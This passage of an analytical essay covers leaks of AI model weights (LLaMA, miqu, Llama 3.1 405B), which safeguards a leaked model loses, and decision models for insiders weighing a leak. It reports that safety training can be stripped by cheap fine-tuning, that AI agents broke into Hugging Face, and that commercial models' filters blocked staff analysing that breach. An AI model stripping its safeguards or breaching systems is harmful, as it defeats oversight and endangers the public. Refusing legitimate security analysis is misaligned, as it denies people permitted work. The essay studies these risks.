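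Presser publicized the link, and Meta disabled it within two hours. He then spent 90 minutes setting up a copy of the files on Cloudflare, a web company that had recently begun offering storage with no charge for downloads. Serving such large files to thousands of people would normally have cost him thousands of dollars.

Meta could disable its own link, but not the torrent or Presser's copy. According to shawwn, in *llama-dl*, the four models totaled about 235 GB, and Presser's copy took 98 minutes to download. By 4 March, the torrent took about six hours.

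The link probably identified the leaker to Meta. Presser assumed that the company had given each approved researcher a different link, and he would have been "shocked" if it did not search its list for a match. He didn't think llamanon was a Meta employee. Meta has never publicly named anyone, and llamanon gave no clear reason for the leak. Presser, who helped spread it under his own name, wanted individual programmers to be able to experiment with the same tools as professional researchers.

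Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice against Presser's repository on 20 March, and GitHub applied it to a network of 403 repositories. Presser's repository held a short download script and the weights were on Cloudflare, so GitHub mainly removed directions to the files. It is also unclear whether copyright covers weights, since a computer calculates them and American law protects only works with a human author. No court seems to have settled the question.

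Meta showed little public concern about the leak. It told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its way of sharing models. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that the company "should have known" the model would spread (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and what it had done to stop them from passing the files on. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. A month after the letter, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

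The senators were right that the leak was foreseeable. Meta had given a valuable file to many outsiders, and only one of them had to break the rules for it to leak. Some of the senators' evidence of harm is weaker. They noted that ChatGPT refused to write a message from a son pretending to need money, while LLaMA wrote it. Meta hadn't trained LLaMA to refuse such requests, so the model it gave approved researchers had the same fault.

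### What people did with LLaMA

At first many people thought LLaMA was bad. Presser found that Meta's sample code had poor settings. For example, it did nothing to discourage repetition, so the model would dwell on one subject. After changing a few settings, he thought it was close to GPT-3, then one of OpenAI's best-known models. A leaked model can therefore seem worse than it is until someone works out how to run it.

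Within weeks, programmers had LLaMA running on laptops. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also describes BasedGPT, a chatbot built to be offensive, and Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that Stanford researchers trained to follow instructions. The senators mentioned that some people had used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and messages. They also counted Alpaca among the troubling results, but blaming the leak for it seems unfair, since Meta had meant researchers like Stanford's to have the model. The Stanford researchers held back Alpaca's weights while they talked to Meta. *Runaway LLaMA* points out that bad actors could ignore the Meta copyright that careful researchers were respecting.

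Presser expected the benefits to outweigh the harm by at least ten to one, but he gave no calculation. Nobody seems to have traced a serious crime to LLaMA, but a scam email doesn't show which model was used to write it. The clearest effect was on hobbyists and small companies, who learned to compress, run and retrain large language models on cheap hardware. Much of the software for this later worked with models that developers released on purpose.

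### miqu and Llama 3.1 405B

In late January 2024, an unknown user uploaded a language model called "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan. Testers noticed that it behaved much like the models of Mistral, a French AI company. According to The Decoder, it matched or beat Mistral's best openly released model in most early tests and came second to GPT-4 on one benchmark.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak within days. According to VentureBeat, he said that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had released an old model. Mistral had made it by retraining Llama 2 for a few selected customers. The leaked copy was quantised (compressed by storing each weight less precisely), and the largest version took up about 49 GB. It also carried a watermark, so Mistral could presumably tell which customer it came from. Mensch didn't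 name the customer or the employee.

He didn't ask for the file's removal either. Slashdot reports that he left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". Mistral lost little by this, because it had better models by then and the leak was good publicity. Hobbyists later built several role-playing models from miqu.

The next leak involved a much larger model but mattered even less. On 22 July 2024, the day before Meta planned to release Llama 3.1 405B, a copy appeared online. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* describes it as an apparently accidental exposure on Hugging Face and gives the size as almost 820 GB. Wallstreetcn's *Meta's Llama-3.1-405B leaked, available for download, outperforming GPT-4o!* (2024) gives 763.84 GB. The figures differ mainly because some software counts a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes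 instead of a billion.

Someone deleted the Hugging Face copy, but a magnet link was already circulating. Wallstreetcn reported download speeds of around 14 megabytes per second. At that speed, the file takes 16 hours to download, so many people who started on the evening of the leak would have finished around the time Meta put the official version online. Some users suspected that Meta had leaked the model deliberately, but there is no good evidence for this, and no leaker has come forward.

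A release that a company regrets can have the same result as a leak. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2 and withdrew it a few hours later because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and reuploaded it elsewhere.

### 2025 and 2026

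No confirmed leak of a frontier model's weights seems to have occurred in 2025 or 2026. The numbat upload of November 2026 would be one if it is genuine, but nobody has shown that it is.

In April 2026, a group of users gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had described as too dangerous to release. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, reports that they apparently guessed where it was located online. Despite the headline, they could only use the model on machines that Anthropic or its partners controlled, and a company can end that kind of access in a way it can't once someone has a copy of the weights.

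Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, reports that OpenAI found the device concealed in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference-room television. The threat was different from a leak of model weights because the device could have picked up secrets about how to train a model. Those secrets may be worth more to a rival than one set of weights.

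No insider at a frontier laboratory is known to have leaked weights on principle. A thief took NovelAI's weights, an approved outsider probably released LLaMA's, a customer's employee released miqu, and somebody seems to have exposed Llama 3.1 405B by mistake. Only Meta's two models came from a company near the frontier, and Meta had chosen to share both with outsiders. This is a small sample. It includes only the leaks that people noticed, and a government that stole a model would have good reasons to keep the theft secret.

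### Size and hardware

The next table compares each model's size with SecureDrop's limit of 500 MB per upload and shows how long a member of the public would need to download the model over a 100-megabit connection.

| Model | Size | Uploads at 500 MB each | Download at 100 Mbit/s | Memory needed to run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image model | About 4 GB | 8 | 5 minutes | A graphics card with 8 GB |
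| miqu (compressed) | About 49 GB | 98 | 65 minutes | About 50 GB |
| LLaMA 65B | 130 GB | 260 | 2.9 hours | 130 GB, or 65 GB at eight bits per weight |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 820 GB | 1,640 | 18 hours | 830 GB, or 208 GB at four bits per weight |
| numbat (unconfirmed) | 7.72 TB | About 15,400 | 7 days | About 85 Trainium2 chips |

Newsroom submission systems can handle only the smallest sets of leaked weights, although a reporter could accept a hard drive. A newspaper probably has little use for the weights beyond confirming that they exist. The public can download most of them overnight, and even numbat would take only about 17 hours at a gigabit per second.

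Running a model is harder than downloading it. An ordinary graphics card can hold only a small fraction of Llama 3.1 405B. *Meta has released and open-sourced Llama 3.1 in three different sizes*, a forum post that reproduces Meta's documentation, says that the full model needs two nodes, large servers that usually hold eight AI chips each. Willison quotes Meta's explanation that storing each weight in eight bits instead of 16 lets the model fit on one node. Can I Run AI Model's *Llama 3.1 405B* lists the model as needing 208 GB at four bits per weight, with some loss of quality, and 130 GB at two bits, where it rates the quality as low.

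People can also rent the hardware. In March 2023 a user quoted by Presser was running LLaMA 65B, compressed to eight bits, on a single rented A100 chip for $1.50 an hour. At Presser's estimate of $2 an hour per chip, the 16 chips needed to run the full Llama 3.1 405B would cost $32 an hour, or about $23,000 a month. Most hobbyists couldn't afford that, but a medium-sized company or an intelligence agency easily could.

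A leak of a large model therefore helps organisations first. A student and a foreign ministry can both read documents published in a newspaper. If numbat were real, only the foreign ministry could run it, at least until someone compressed it or used its answers to train a smaller model. In *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, thezvi expected Llama 3.1 405B to be used mainly to train other models, and suggested that the 70-billion-weight version might be good enough for many practical purposes.

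Selling access to a stolen model is less promising. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that even a state such as Russia could not match OpenAI's prices because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. He makes an exception for a model that nobody else offers and is unusually good for its cost. A thief could still use the weights privately, or study them for ways to attack the original model.

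### Which safeguards are lost

When someone uses a commercial model through a website, the company can check the question before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the user. It can also look for patterns of misuse across many conversations, close an account or ask customers who they are. These controls run on the company's computers, so a leaked copy of the weights doesn't include them.

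The company also loses the ability to correct its mistakes. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

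Refusals do come with the leaked file, because developers train them into the model itself. But they are easy to remove with fine-tuning, a small amount of extra training on new examples. Thezvi quotes Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a safety organisation, as saying that his team could strip the safety training from Llama 3 70B in minutes for 50 cents. A leaked checkpoint from the middle of training may not have been trained to refuse yet.

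The security company ThreatDown counted 75 new models without guardrails on Hugging Face in July 2025 and 822 in April 2026. Many of these are probably small variations on one another, and the counts don't measure misuse. Some of the harm is well established, though. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse images.

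There are also legitimate reasons to want an unrestricted model. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff tried to use leading commercial models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safety filters blocked the work. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers. Its weights were already public, so they didn't need a leak.

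### Protections that survive modification

Teaching a model something it never learned is much harder than removing its refusals. Developers can try to use this by deleting dangerous material from the training data. Casper and colleagues review several experiments with this method, and the results depend heavily on what the developers removed.

Filtering out a whole scientific field seems to work fairly well. In a 2025 study that Casper and colleagues cite, Kyle O'Brien and others trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text with material related to biological weapons removed. Up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material failed to teach the models the subject, and the filtering left their performance on other tasks about the same. It used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents, and the models could still use dangerous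 information if someone supplied it in the question.

Filtering has worked less well at reducing toxic language and preserving refusals, where the problem is more the model's behaviour than its technical knowledge. Its results have also been disappointing in narrower scientific subjects, and one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective. Whether to filter out hacking knowledge is an open question, because a model that can't find a flaw in a program can't help fix it either.

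Casper and colleagues acknowledge that someone with enough data and enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make that slow and difficult. A bioweapons filter that takes a team of specialists several months to undo would stop most attackers, though perhaps not a government.

A developer that plans to publish its model's weights has a strong reason to filter hazardous knowledge out of the training data, because nothing else will protect the model after release. A developer that plans to keep the weights private can leave that knowledge in for legitimate scientists to use and rely on checks at its website. The private model is safer than the published one unless its weights leak, in which case it is more dangerous.

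### How much does a leak add?

Anyone can already download a capable model and run it without supervision. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that China's enthusiasm for such models is narrowing its gap with the United States. A leak adds the capabilities that open-weight models lack, until those models match them.

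A leaked model's lead over open-weight models is L − m months, where L is how far open models trail the frontier and m is how far the leaked model trails it. If open models trail by nine months and the leaked model was at the frontier three months ago, open models should catch up with it in about six months. If both trail by six months, the leaked model has no lead.

The four confirmed leaks fit this reasoning quite well. Llama 3.1 405B leaked one day before its release. miqu was an old model, only slightly better than one Mistral had already released. NovelAI's weights were a specialised version of a public model, although nobody else had a comparable anime generator at the time. LLaMA added the most to what was already public. Presser told The Verge that the largest public language model until then had 20 billion weights. This overlooks BLOOM, a 2022 model with 176 billion, but LLaMA was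 better for its size than anything else people could download. Even so, Falcon-40B, an open model from Abu Dhabi, was competing with it by the end of May 2023, less than three months after the leak.

Models also become outdated quickly. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* shows that the model ranked second of the 67 the group was tracking at its release in July 2024. By mid-2026 it had fallen to 169th of 248. Someone who had stolen it at great risk would now have a worse model than many that can be downloaded for free.

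However, a model's rank measures its commercial value better than its danger. Llama 3.1 405B can still do everything it could do in 2024, and if a model can help a novice make a pathogen, it can still do so after a better one is released. The harm a leak causes beyond what would have happened anyway does fall with time. But six months of early access could still matter a great deal if software companies were using those months to fix flaws that the model can find, or if a single misuse could kill thousands of people.

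The reasoning also assumes that open models will keep catching up in every subject, but they may not in the most dangerous ones. If open-weight developers manage to filter out knowledge of biological weapons, a leaked model from a company that left it in could remain the best available source of that knowledge for years, even after newer models had surpassed it in everything else.

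## How cheaper disclosure changes an insider's decision

An insider considering a leak has to weigh the benefit to the public against the harm to other people and the risk to themselves. A simple formula separates these considerations, making it easier to see what the technology has changed.

### A simple model

Leaking beats the best alternative when

pB − H − qC − K > A

- p is the chance that the leak has the public effect the insider wants, such as ending an illegal programme.
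- B is the benefit if it does.
- H is the expected harm to other people.
- q is the chance that someone identifies the insider.
- C is the personal cost of being identified, such as prison, exile or a lost career.
- K is the effort of copying the material and getting it published.
- A is the value of the best alternative, which might be complaining to an inspector general, resigning or doing nothing.

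The values are points on one arbitrary scale. Nobody can measure them precisely, and few insiders decide with a formula. The formula also describes only a principled leaker, since someone who wants revenge may not care about B or H.

Daniel Ellsberg expected to go to prison for leaking the Pentagon Papers, so his q was close to 1. His C was potentially the rest of his life in prison, and his K was about twenty months of copying and persuasion. To go ahead despite all this, he must have thought pB was very large.

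| Technology | Terms it lowers | Terms it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Digital copying | K | B and H, because a leak can be much larger |
| Submission systems and Tor | K, and q if the main danger is someone watching the network | |
| Publishing without an editor | K | p, because no editor can refuse, and H, because nobody redacts |
| Torrents and mirrors | K | p, because a court can't stop the release, and H, because nobody can withdraw it |
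| Access logs and text analysis | | q |

None of these technologies changes C, which depends on courts and employers. They don't change what a particular file shows either.

The value of q is hard to estimate. From 2005 to 2009 the FBI identified a suspect in about 8% of reported leaks, but in roughly half of the leaks it investigated. The second figure is a better guide for someone releasing an archive, because the government would almost certainly investigate the release.

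### Easier is not the same as justified

The first two terms, pB − H, represent the leak's effect on everyone except the leaker. The next two, qC + K, represent the burden on the leaker. A prison sentence for the leaker also counts as a harm when judging the leak overall, but it is usually small next to the public stakes. A safer channel therefore makes leaking more attractive to the insider but hardly changes whether the leak does more good than harm.

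Suppose a leak would do the public 10 points of good, and a complaint to an inspector general would do 20. The insider weighs each option by subtracting the harm to herself from the public good. If she complains, her managers would retaliate and do her 16 points of harm, so complaining has a net value of 4. Leaking would do her 30 points of harm, for a net value of −20, so she complains. A secure submission system then reduces the harm from leaking to 5 points. Leaking now has a net value of 5, which is more than 4, so she leaks, and the public gets 10 points of good instead of 20.

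Protecting people who complain would have worked better here. If the law had reduced the harm she faced for complaining from 16 points to 5, complaining would have been worth 15 points to her, and she would still have chosen it.

Personal risk also prevents some mistaken leaks. Suppose insiders can overestimate a leak's public value by up to 20 points, and the alternative to leaking is worth zero. An insider who expects personal harm of 50 points leaks only if she believes the public value is above 50, so its true value is above 30. If the expected harm falls to 5, she might release something that harms the public, with a true value close to −15. The danger is greater when many people hold the same file, since one mistaken insider is enough to release it.

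Fear doesn't reliably separate harmful leaks from useful ones, though. It stops careful people with families from exposing serious crimes, but it didn't stop Jack Teixeira from posting classified intelligence to impress his friends. If most of the leaks that fear prevents would do good, channels that make leaking less risky help the public on balance.

### Have cheaper channels produced more leaks?

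If K and q have fallen, the model predicts more leaks. The longest relevant series is the number of "crimes reports", or referrals, that American agencies send to the Justice Department to report disclosures of classified information.

| Period | Referrals per year |
|---|---|
| Late 1990s | About 50 |
| 2005–2009 | 37 |
| 2010–2016 | 39 |
| 2017–2020 | 84 |

The first figure comes from Attorney General Janet Reno's testimony in 2000, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes. The others are averages of the Justice Department's counts. The 2020 count is the 55 referrals that Mallory (2023), a department official, gives for the whole year. The Intercept's *Trump Administration Referred a Record Number of Leaks for Criminal Investigation* (2021) gave the same number for the first three quarters.

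These numbers don't fit the prediction well. Agencies reported fewer leaks a year in the decade after WikiLeaks opened than before it. The lowest count was 18, in 2015, when newspapers were already installing SecureDrop. The same Federation of American Scientists article suggests that the most sustained leaking of top-secret material may have been in the late 1990s, when secrets appeared every few days in Bill Gertz's reporting for the Washington Times.

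Referrals rose from 38 to 120 in 2017. A new president took office that year, and no important leaking technology appeared. POGO, a group that investigates government misconduct, found that many of the referrals concerned leaks from months or years earlier, under President Obama. The CIA was responsible for much of the increase. Part of the increase therefore came from agencies reporting leaks more often. Leaking itself probably increased too, since the Federation of American Scientists (2019) notes that the 2018 total, though lower than in 2017, was higher than any reported before President Trump took office.

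The number of referrals is a particularly bad measure of mass disclosure because it reflects how many leaks occurred, not how large they were. Chelsea Manning's leak of hundreds of thousands of files may have led to no more referrals than a few news stories would have. The Federation of American Scientists notes that neither her leak in 2010 nor Edward Snowden's in 2013 clearly stands out in the figures. There were 33 referrals in 2010, fewer than in 2009 or 2011.

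Prosecutions mostly reflect what the government can prove and wants to pursue. According to The Intercept, prosecutors charged about three people with leaking to the press before Obama took office, about eight under Obama, and eight in President Trump's first term, although referrals per year had more than doubled. In 1997 George Tenet, soon to be CIA director, told senators that his agency reported leaks every week and was "never successful in litigating one". Better records of who opened and printed a file could explain the later rise in prosecutions even if leaking had stayed the same.

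The next set of figures will be just as hard to interpret. WMAL's *Hegseth* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and the Justice Department have created a joint task force to find and prosecute leakers. In October 2026 the FBI arrested a contractor accused of passing defence secrets to someone who posted them in an online publication, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026). Gosztola (2026), in *The Leak Investigations Will Continue Until Morale Improves*, counts 19 subpoenas and other legal orders to journalists and news outlets since January 2025, most of them from leak investigations. The number of referrals over the same period is unknown.

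Leaked archives have grown. InfoconDB's *Leaks and Hacks* (2022), the listing for a conference talk, says DDoSecrets had published more than 70 terabytes since 2018. On an undated fundraising page, DDoSecrets now claims over 430 datasets and well over 100 terabytes.

But many of these files came from outsiders. The Intercept reports that mostly anonymous hackers supplied the group's large collection of Russian data. *Leak site publishes data on more than 41,000 DHS employees* (Starks, 2026) describes an October 2026 release of records that hacktivists had obtained on staff and contractors at the US Department of Homeland Security. The size of a leak is also a poor measure of its importance. The numbat upload alone, which may be fake, is about a thirteenth the size of a 100-terabyte library.

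The evidence that easier copying made leaks bigger is much stronger than the evidence that anonymous channels made them more frequent. The model offers a plausible explanation. Copying a million files now takes hardly more effort than copying ten, so K no longer limits the size of a leak. For most insiders, however, the decision to leak probably depends on loyalty, on C and on the employer's own records, which a submission system doesn't affect. A better test would compare how many insiders contacted similar newsrooms with and without such a system, but newsrooms rarely discuss their sources.

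### The value of waiting

The model so far treats the choice as now or never, but an insider can usually wait, and publication is irreversible. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why the option to wait matters when deciding whether to develop wild land, which is also irreversible. Waiting a year to build on a valley keeps open the option of preserving it, which building would permanently remove.

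Suppose a leak is equally likely to be worth +100, perhaps because the files show a crime, or −80, perhaps because they describe a legal operation and endanger the people in it. Leaking now has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 = +10. If the only alternative were to do nothing forever, the insider should leak.

But suppose she can find out which case she is in by waiting. She will then leak only in the good case, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50, multiplied by the fraction d of the leak's value that remains after the delay. Waiting is better than leaking now if 50d > 10, or d > 0.2, so it is better even if the delay destroys three quarters of the leak's value.

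If she loses nothing by delaying, waiting gains her an average of 40 points, all from removing a 50% chance of making a mistake that would lose her 80.

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives the general formula. The option value is E[max{X, Y}] − max{E[X], E[Y]}, where X and Y are the uncertain values of the two choices and E means the average. The first part is the average result of choosing after learning the facts, and the second is the best average result of choosing before learning them. The first part is never smaller than the second. Here X is the value of leaking and Y is the value of staying silent, which is zero, so the option value is 50 − 10 = 40.

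Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the same idea for business investment. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) imagines a factory that costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth an expected $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth an expected $386 today, even though the firm gives up a year of sales.

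Fisher argued that the two approaches are formally equivalent, but Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes them more carefully. Arrow and Fisher's version measures the value of learning while the choice is still open, and Dixit and Pindyck's measures the net gain from postponing. If d is 0.9 in the leak example, waiting is worth 45, which is 36 more than waiting without learning anything (worth 9) and 35 more than leaking immediately. The comparison with leaking immediately matters for the insider's decision.

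Waiting is worthwhile only if the insider can learn something in the meantime. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the chance to gather new information as a condition for this, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Suppose the insider can only ask a lawyer who judges such cases correctly 80% of the time. If she follows the advice, she gains on average 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40 from good leaks and loses 0.5 × 0.2 × 80 = 8 from bad ones. Waiting is then worth 32d, so d has to exceed about 0.31 for waiting to be better than leaking now. If the lawyer is right less than about 56% of the time, the advice won't change her decision, so she gains nothing by waiting for it.

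### When waiting is a mistake

While the insider investigates, she may lose her access, somebody may destroy the evidence, or the wrongdoing may continue. If she has a 10% chance each month of losing the opportunity to leak, d falls to 0.21 after 15 months and 0.19 after 16. In the original example, she could therefore spend up to 15 months finding out the truth.

Continuing harm can greatly shorten the time it is worth waiting. Suppose the files, if they show a crime, concern a programme that does 20 points of damage every month until someone exposes it. A good leak is then worth 100 − 20t after t months. Since the chance of a good leak is one half, waiting is worth 50 − 10t, which is better than leaking now only if the insider can learn the truth in less than four months.

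Ellsberg came to think he had waited far too long. In an essay in Common Dreams (2011), he wrote that in August 1964 he already had documents in his Pentagon safe contradicting the official account of an attack on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin. Congress relied on that account when it passed the resolution authorising military action in Vietnam. Ellsberg gave the evidence to the Senate foreign relations committee in 1969. Senator Wayne Morse told him that if the committee had received it in 1964, the resolution "would never have gotten out of committee". Ellsberg advised officials who knew of similar plans not to repeat his mistake.

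Morse may have been too confident, since only he and one other senator had voted against the resolution. But the timing argument is sound. A document that could have changed a vote loses most of its value once Congress has voted, so d can fall to almost nothing in a day.

A war is also irreversible. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, considers a similar trade-off in pollution policy, where a government can't recover money spent on controls and the damage from delay is slow to reverse. In his example, waiting ten years to decide on a $2 billion policy saves an expected $1.33 billion and costs $1.243 billion in extra damage, so waiting is slightly better. If the pollution fades at 1% a year instead of 2%, the cost of waiting rises to $1.492 billion, and the government should act immediately.

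An insider therefore has the most reason to wait when a leak could do permanent harm and the wrongdoing can safely continue for a while, and the least when people are dying and the files put few others at risk.

### An archive and a weights file

The next table applies the original model to three leaks, using illustrative numbers throughout. The insider has a 50% chance of being identified, roughly the FBI's success rate in the leaks it investigated. The alternative is a formal complaint, which has a 10% chance of achieving the same benefit. The complaint is worth 0.1 × 200 = 20 points, minus 5 for the trouble it causes the insider, which leaves 15.

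| | Archive, through an editor | Archive, uploaded unread | Weights file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of public effect (p) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Benefit (B) | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Harm to others (H) | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Chance of being identified (q) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Personal cost (C) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Effort (K) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Value of leaking | 25 | −15 | −55 |
| Value of complaining (A) | 15 | 15 | 15 |

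The archive is worth leaking through an editor, but it would not have been if disclosure had been about as hard for the insider as it was for Ellsberg. In that case, with q at 0.9 and K at 30, the value of leaking would drop to −40. Easier disclosure here allows a leak that benefits the public, which gains 80 points instead of the 20 it would gain from a complaint.

Uploading the same archive unread is a mistake, and it differs from the edited version only in the harm that an editor would have prevented. If the upload were perfectly anonymous and effortless, its value would rise to 40 and the insider would prefer it to complaining. But it would still do the public only half as much good as the edited version.

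The expected harm from leaking the weights file is 60 points, with 50 from a 1% chance of catastrophic misuse that would do 5,000 points of harm and 10 from lesser harm. The benefit is less likely because weights contain no memos or emails, so they prove little about what managers knew. Even if the leak were effortless and perfectly anonymous, its expected value would be 0.3 × 200 − 60 = 0, which is less than that of a complaint.

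This result depends almost entirely on the assumed 1% chance of catastrophe. An insider who put the chance at 0.1% would calculate H as 15. At the current personal cost of 55, she still wouldn't leak, because the value would be 60 − 15 − 55 = −10. If leaking became anonymous and its personal cost fell to zero, the value would rise to 45 and she would leak. Whether she was right would depend on whether the true chance was closer to 0.1% or 1%, which she can't reliably find out. The consequences of leaking an archive are also uncertain, but she can at least read some of it and look for the names of people it might endanger.

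If she wants to expose wrongdoing, leaking the company's internal documents through an editor may be a better alternative than complaining. On these numbers it is worth 25, while leaking the weights would be worth only 5 even if it did no harm.

### Why an archive leaves more choices

An insider with an archive can release part of it and see what happens. Suppose the whole archive is worth +100 or −80, as before, and she first releases a representative tenth. She gains 10 points or loses 8. If the reaction shows that the leak was a mistake, she stops. Otherwise she releases the rest and gains another 90. The expected value is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 8 = 46, much better than the 10 points from releasing everything at once. It is almost as good as the 50 from waiting and learning the truth, if waiting loses no points.

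In a real archive, the worst file may be in the first tenth, but leakers and publishers do use this method. When WikiLeaks published a single cable, Manning learned that her uploads were arriving, and she then sent much more. Ellsberg never gave the newspapers the volumes on peace negotiations.

The theory is less settled when people can choose how much to do. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, explain that Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their result for all-or-nothing decisions, or for benefits that rise in proportion to the amount. Later economists found cases where the prospect of learning more didn't make people more cautious. Narain and colleagues argue that the original result still holds widely and that real exceptions are unusual. Leaking an archive adds a complication, because releasing a small part of it can produce the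 information the insider is waiting for.

Leaking a weights file is close to an all-or-nothing decision. A tenth of the file can't run, so releasing that much reveals almost nothing about what people would do with the whole. An editor also can't black out the dangerous parts.

An editor could still refuse to publish the weights, and most probably would. For an archive, the editor's second opinion is valuable. An editor who judges leaks correctly 80% of the time would raise the expected value of the +100 or −80 archive from 10 to 32, as the lawyer did. But a newspaper can do little for a weights leak except refuse it, so someone determined to release the file has little reason to involve one instead of posting a torrent.

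An insider could take partial measures, such as asking an outside evaluator to test the model under supervision or giving a reporter the results of the company's own tests. These would show what the model can do without releasing the weights. But they would not help an insider who objects to the company controlling the model.

### The strongest case for leaking weights

Suppose a company has trained a model far better than anyone else's at research, hacking and persuasion, and a few executives decide who may use it. Everyone else bears the risks without having agreed to them, and voters can't object to a system they don't know exists. A newspaper story would inform them but wouldn't reduce the company's power. Regulators may be too slow, or the government may want the model for itself. An insider might therefore conclude that only releasing the weights would let other people study the model,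 defend themselves against it and compete with its owners.

Waiting is also dangerous in this scenario. If the company's lead lets it entrench itself, exposing it later may not help. The harm from delay would then be as permanent as the harm from a leak, which would make the usual argument for patience much weaker.

This argument raises B in the model. If preventing such a concentration of power is worth 1,000 points instead of 200, and p is still 0.3, the weights leak is worth 300 − 60 − 55 = 185. A complaint with a 10% chance of the same benefit is worth only 95, so a sincere and careful insider could conclude that the leak is the better choice.

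The best reply is that p would be much lower than 0.3, because a leak wouldn't spread the power far. The company would keep its copy, its computers and the staff who are building the next model. At first, a very large model would mainly help rival companies and intelligence agencies, and by the time hobbyists had a smaller version, the company might have something better. If p is 0.05, the leak is worth 50 − 60 − 55 = −65, and it would do more harm than good even if nobody could trace it.

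The argument from consent also applies to the leaker. People harmed by a criminal using the leaked model didn't agree to that risk, just as they didn't agree to the company's secrecy. One employee would have made the decision for them, and unlike the company, she couldn't reverse it. If secrecy is the main wrong, leaking documents instead of the model would end it at far less risk.

The reply seems stronger in most realistic cases, but it is weaker for a model small enough to run on ordinary computers, because a leak really would give many people the same tool. It is also weaker if the owners are about to use the model to seize power and have already blocked every other form of exposure. An insider would need good evidence of both, and that evidence would be worth publishing first. Ellsberg regretted waiting, but according to the Whistleblowers Blog, he told an audience that some secrets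 should be leaked and others can only do harm.

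## Whether an anonymous leak can be a principled one

An insider who plans to leak has to decide whether to put her name to it. Staying anonymous may keep her out of prison. But in the tradition of civil disobedience, people who break the law on principle do so openly and accept the punishment.

### The traditional test

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known definition of civil disobedience in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He defined it as a "public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act" that breaks the law, normally to change a law or policy (quoted in Brownlee's *The Civil Disobedience of Edward Snowden*, 2016). Rawls's protester gives fair notice and is willing to accept the legal consequences. This shows "fidelity to law", meaning that she opposes a particular law or policy but not the legal system.

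Someone who risks prison for a cause probably believes in it. By submitting to a court, she also shows that she doesn't consider herself above the law. Just Security's *Is Edward Snowden Engaged in Civil Disobedience?* describes critics who used both arguments against Snowden because he stayed abroad. At a hearing in a 2009 leak case, the American judge T. S. Ellis said he had no problem with people disclosing secrets "if they are held accountable for it". Aftergood (2014), in *Secrets and Leaks*, suggests that Snowden's flight was arguably a deeper breach of faith than breaking his secrecy agreement.

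Hardly any leaker could pass Rawls's whole test, because an insider who announced a plan to copy secret files would immediately lose access to them. Even Ellsberg copied the Pentagon Papers in secret and hid from the FBI until he had sent out his last set of copies. But he then surrendered and stood trial, whereas an anonymous leaker neither gives notice nor accepts a penalty.

An anonymous leaker may still be sincere. Suppose half of all leakers act on principle, and 40% of those give their names, compared with 5% of the others. A named leaker then has an 89% chance of being principled, and an anonymous one 39%. If harsher sentences reduce the shares who give their names to 10% and 1% respectively, the chance for a named leaker barely changes, at 91%, but for an anonymous one it rises to 48%, close to the 50% for all leakers. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why anonymity is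 weak evidence of a bad motive when almost everyone has good reason to hide.

### Sagar's case for giving a name

The political theorist Rahul Sagar has a more specific objection to anonymity in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013). He thinks leaks are the main way to expose abuses of secrecy, because Congress can't ask about a programme it has never heard of and judges tend to defer to the government on national security. But he objects that a leaker, whom voters can't remove, overrules officials who answer to voters at least indirectly.

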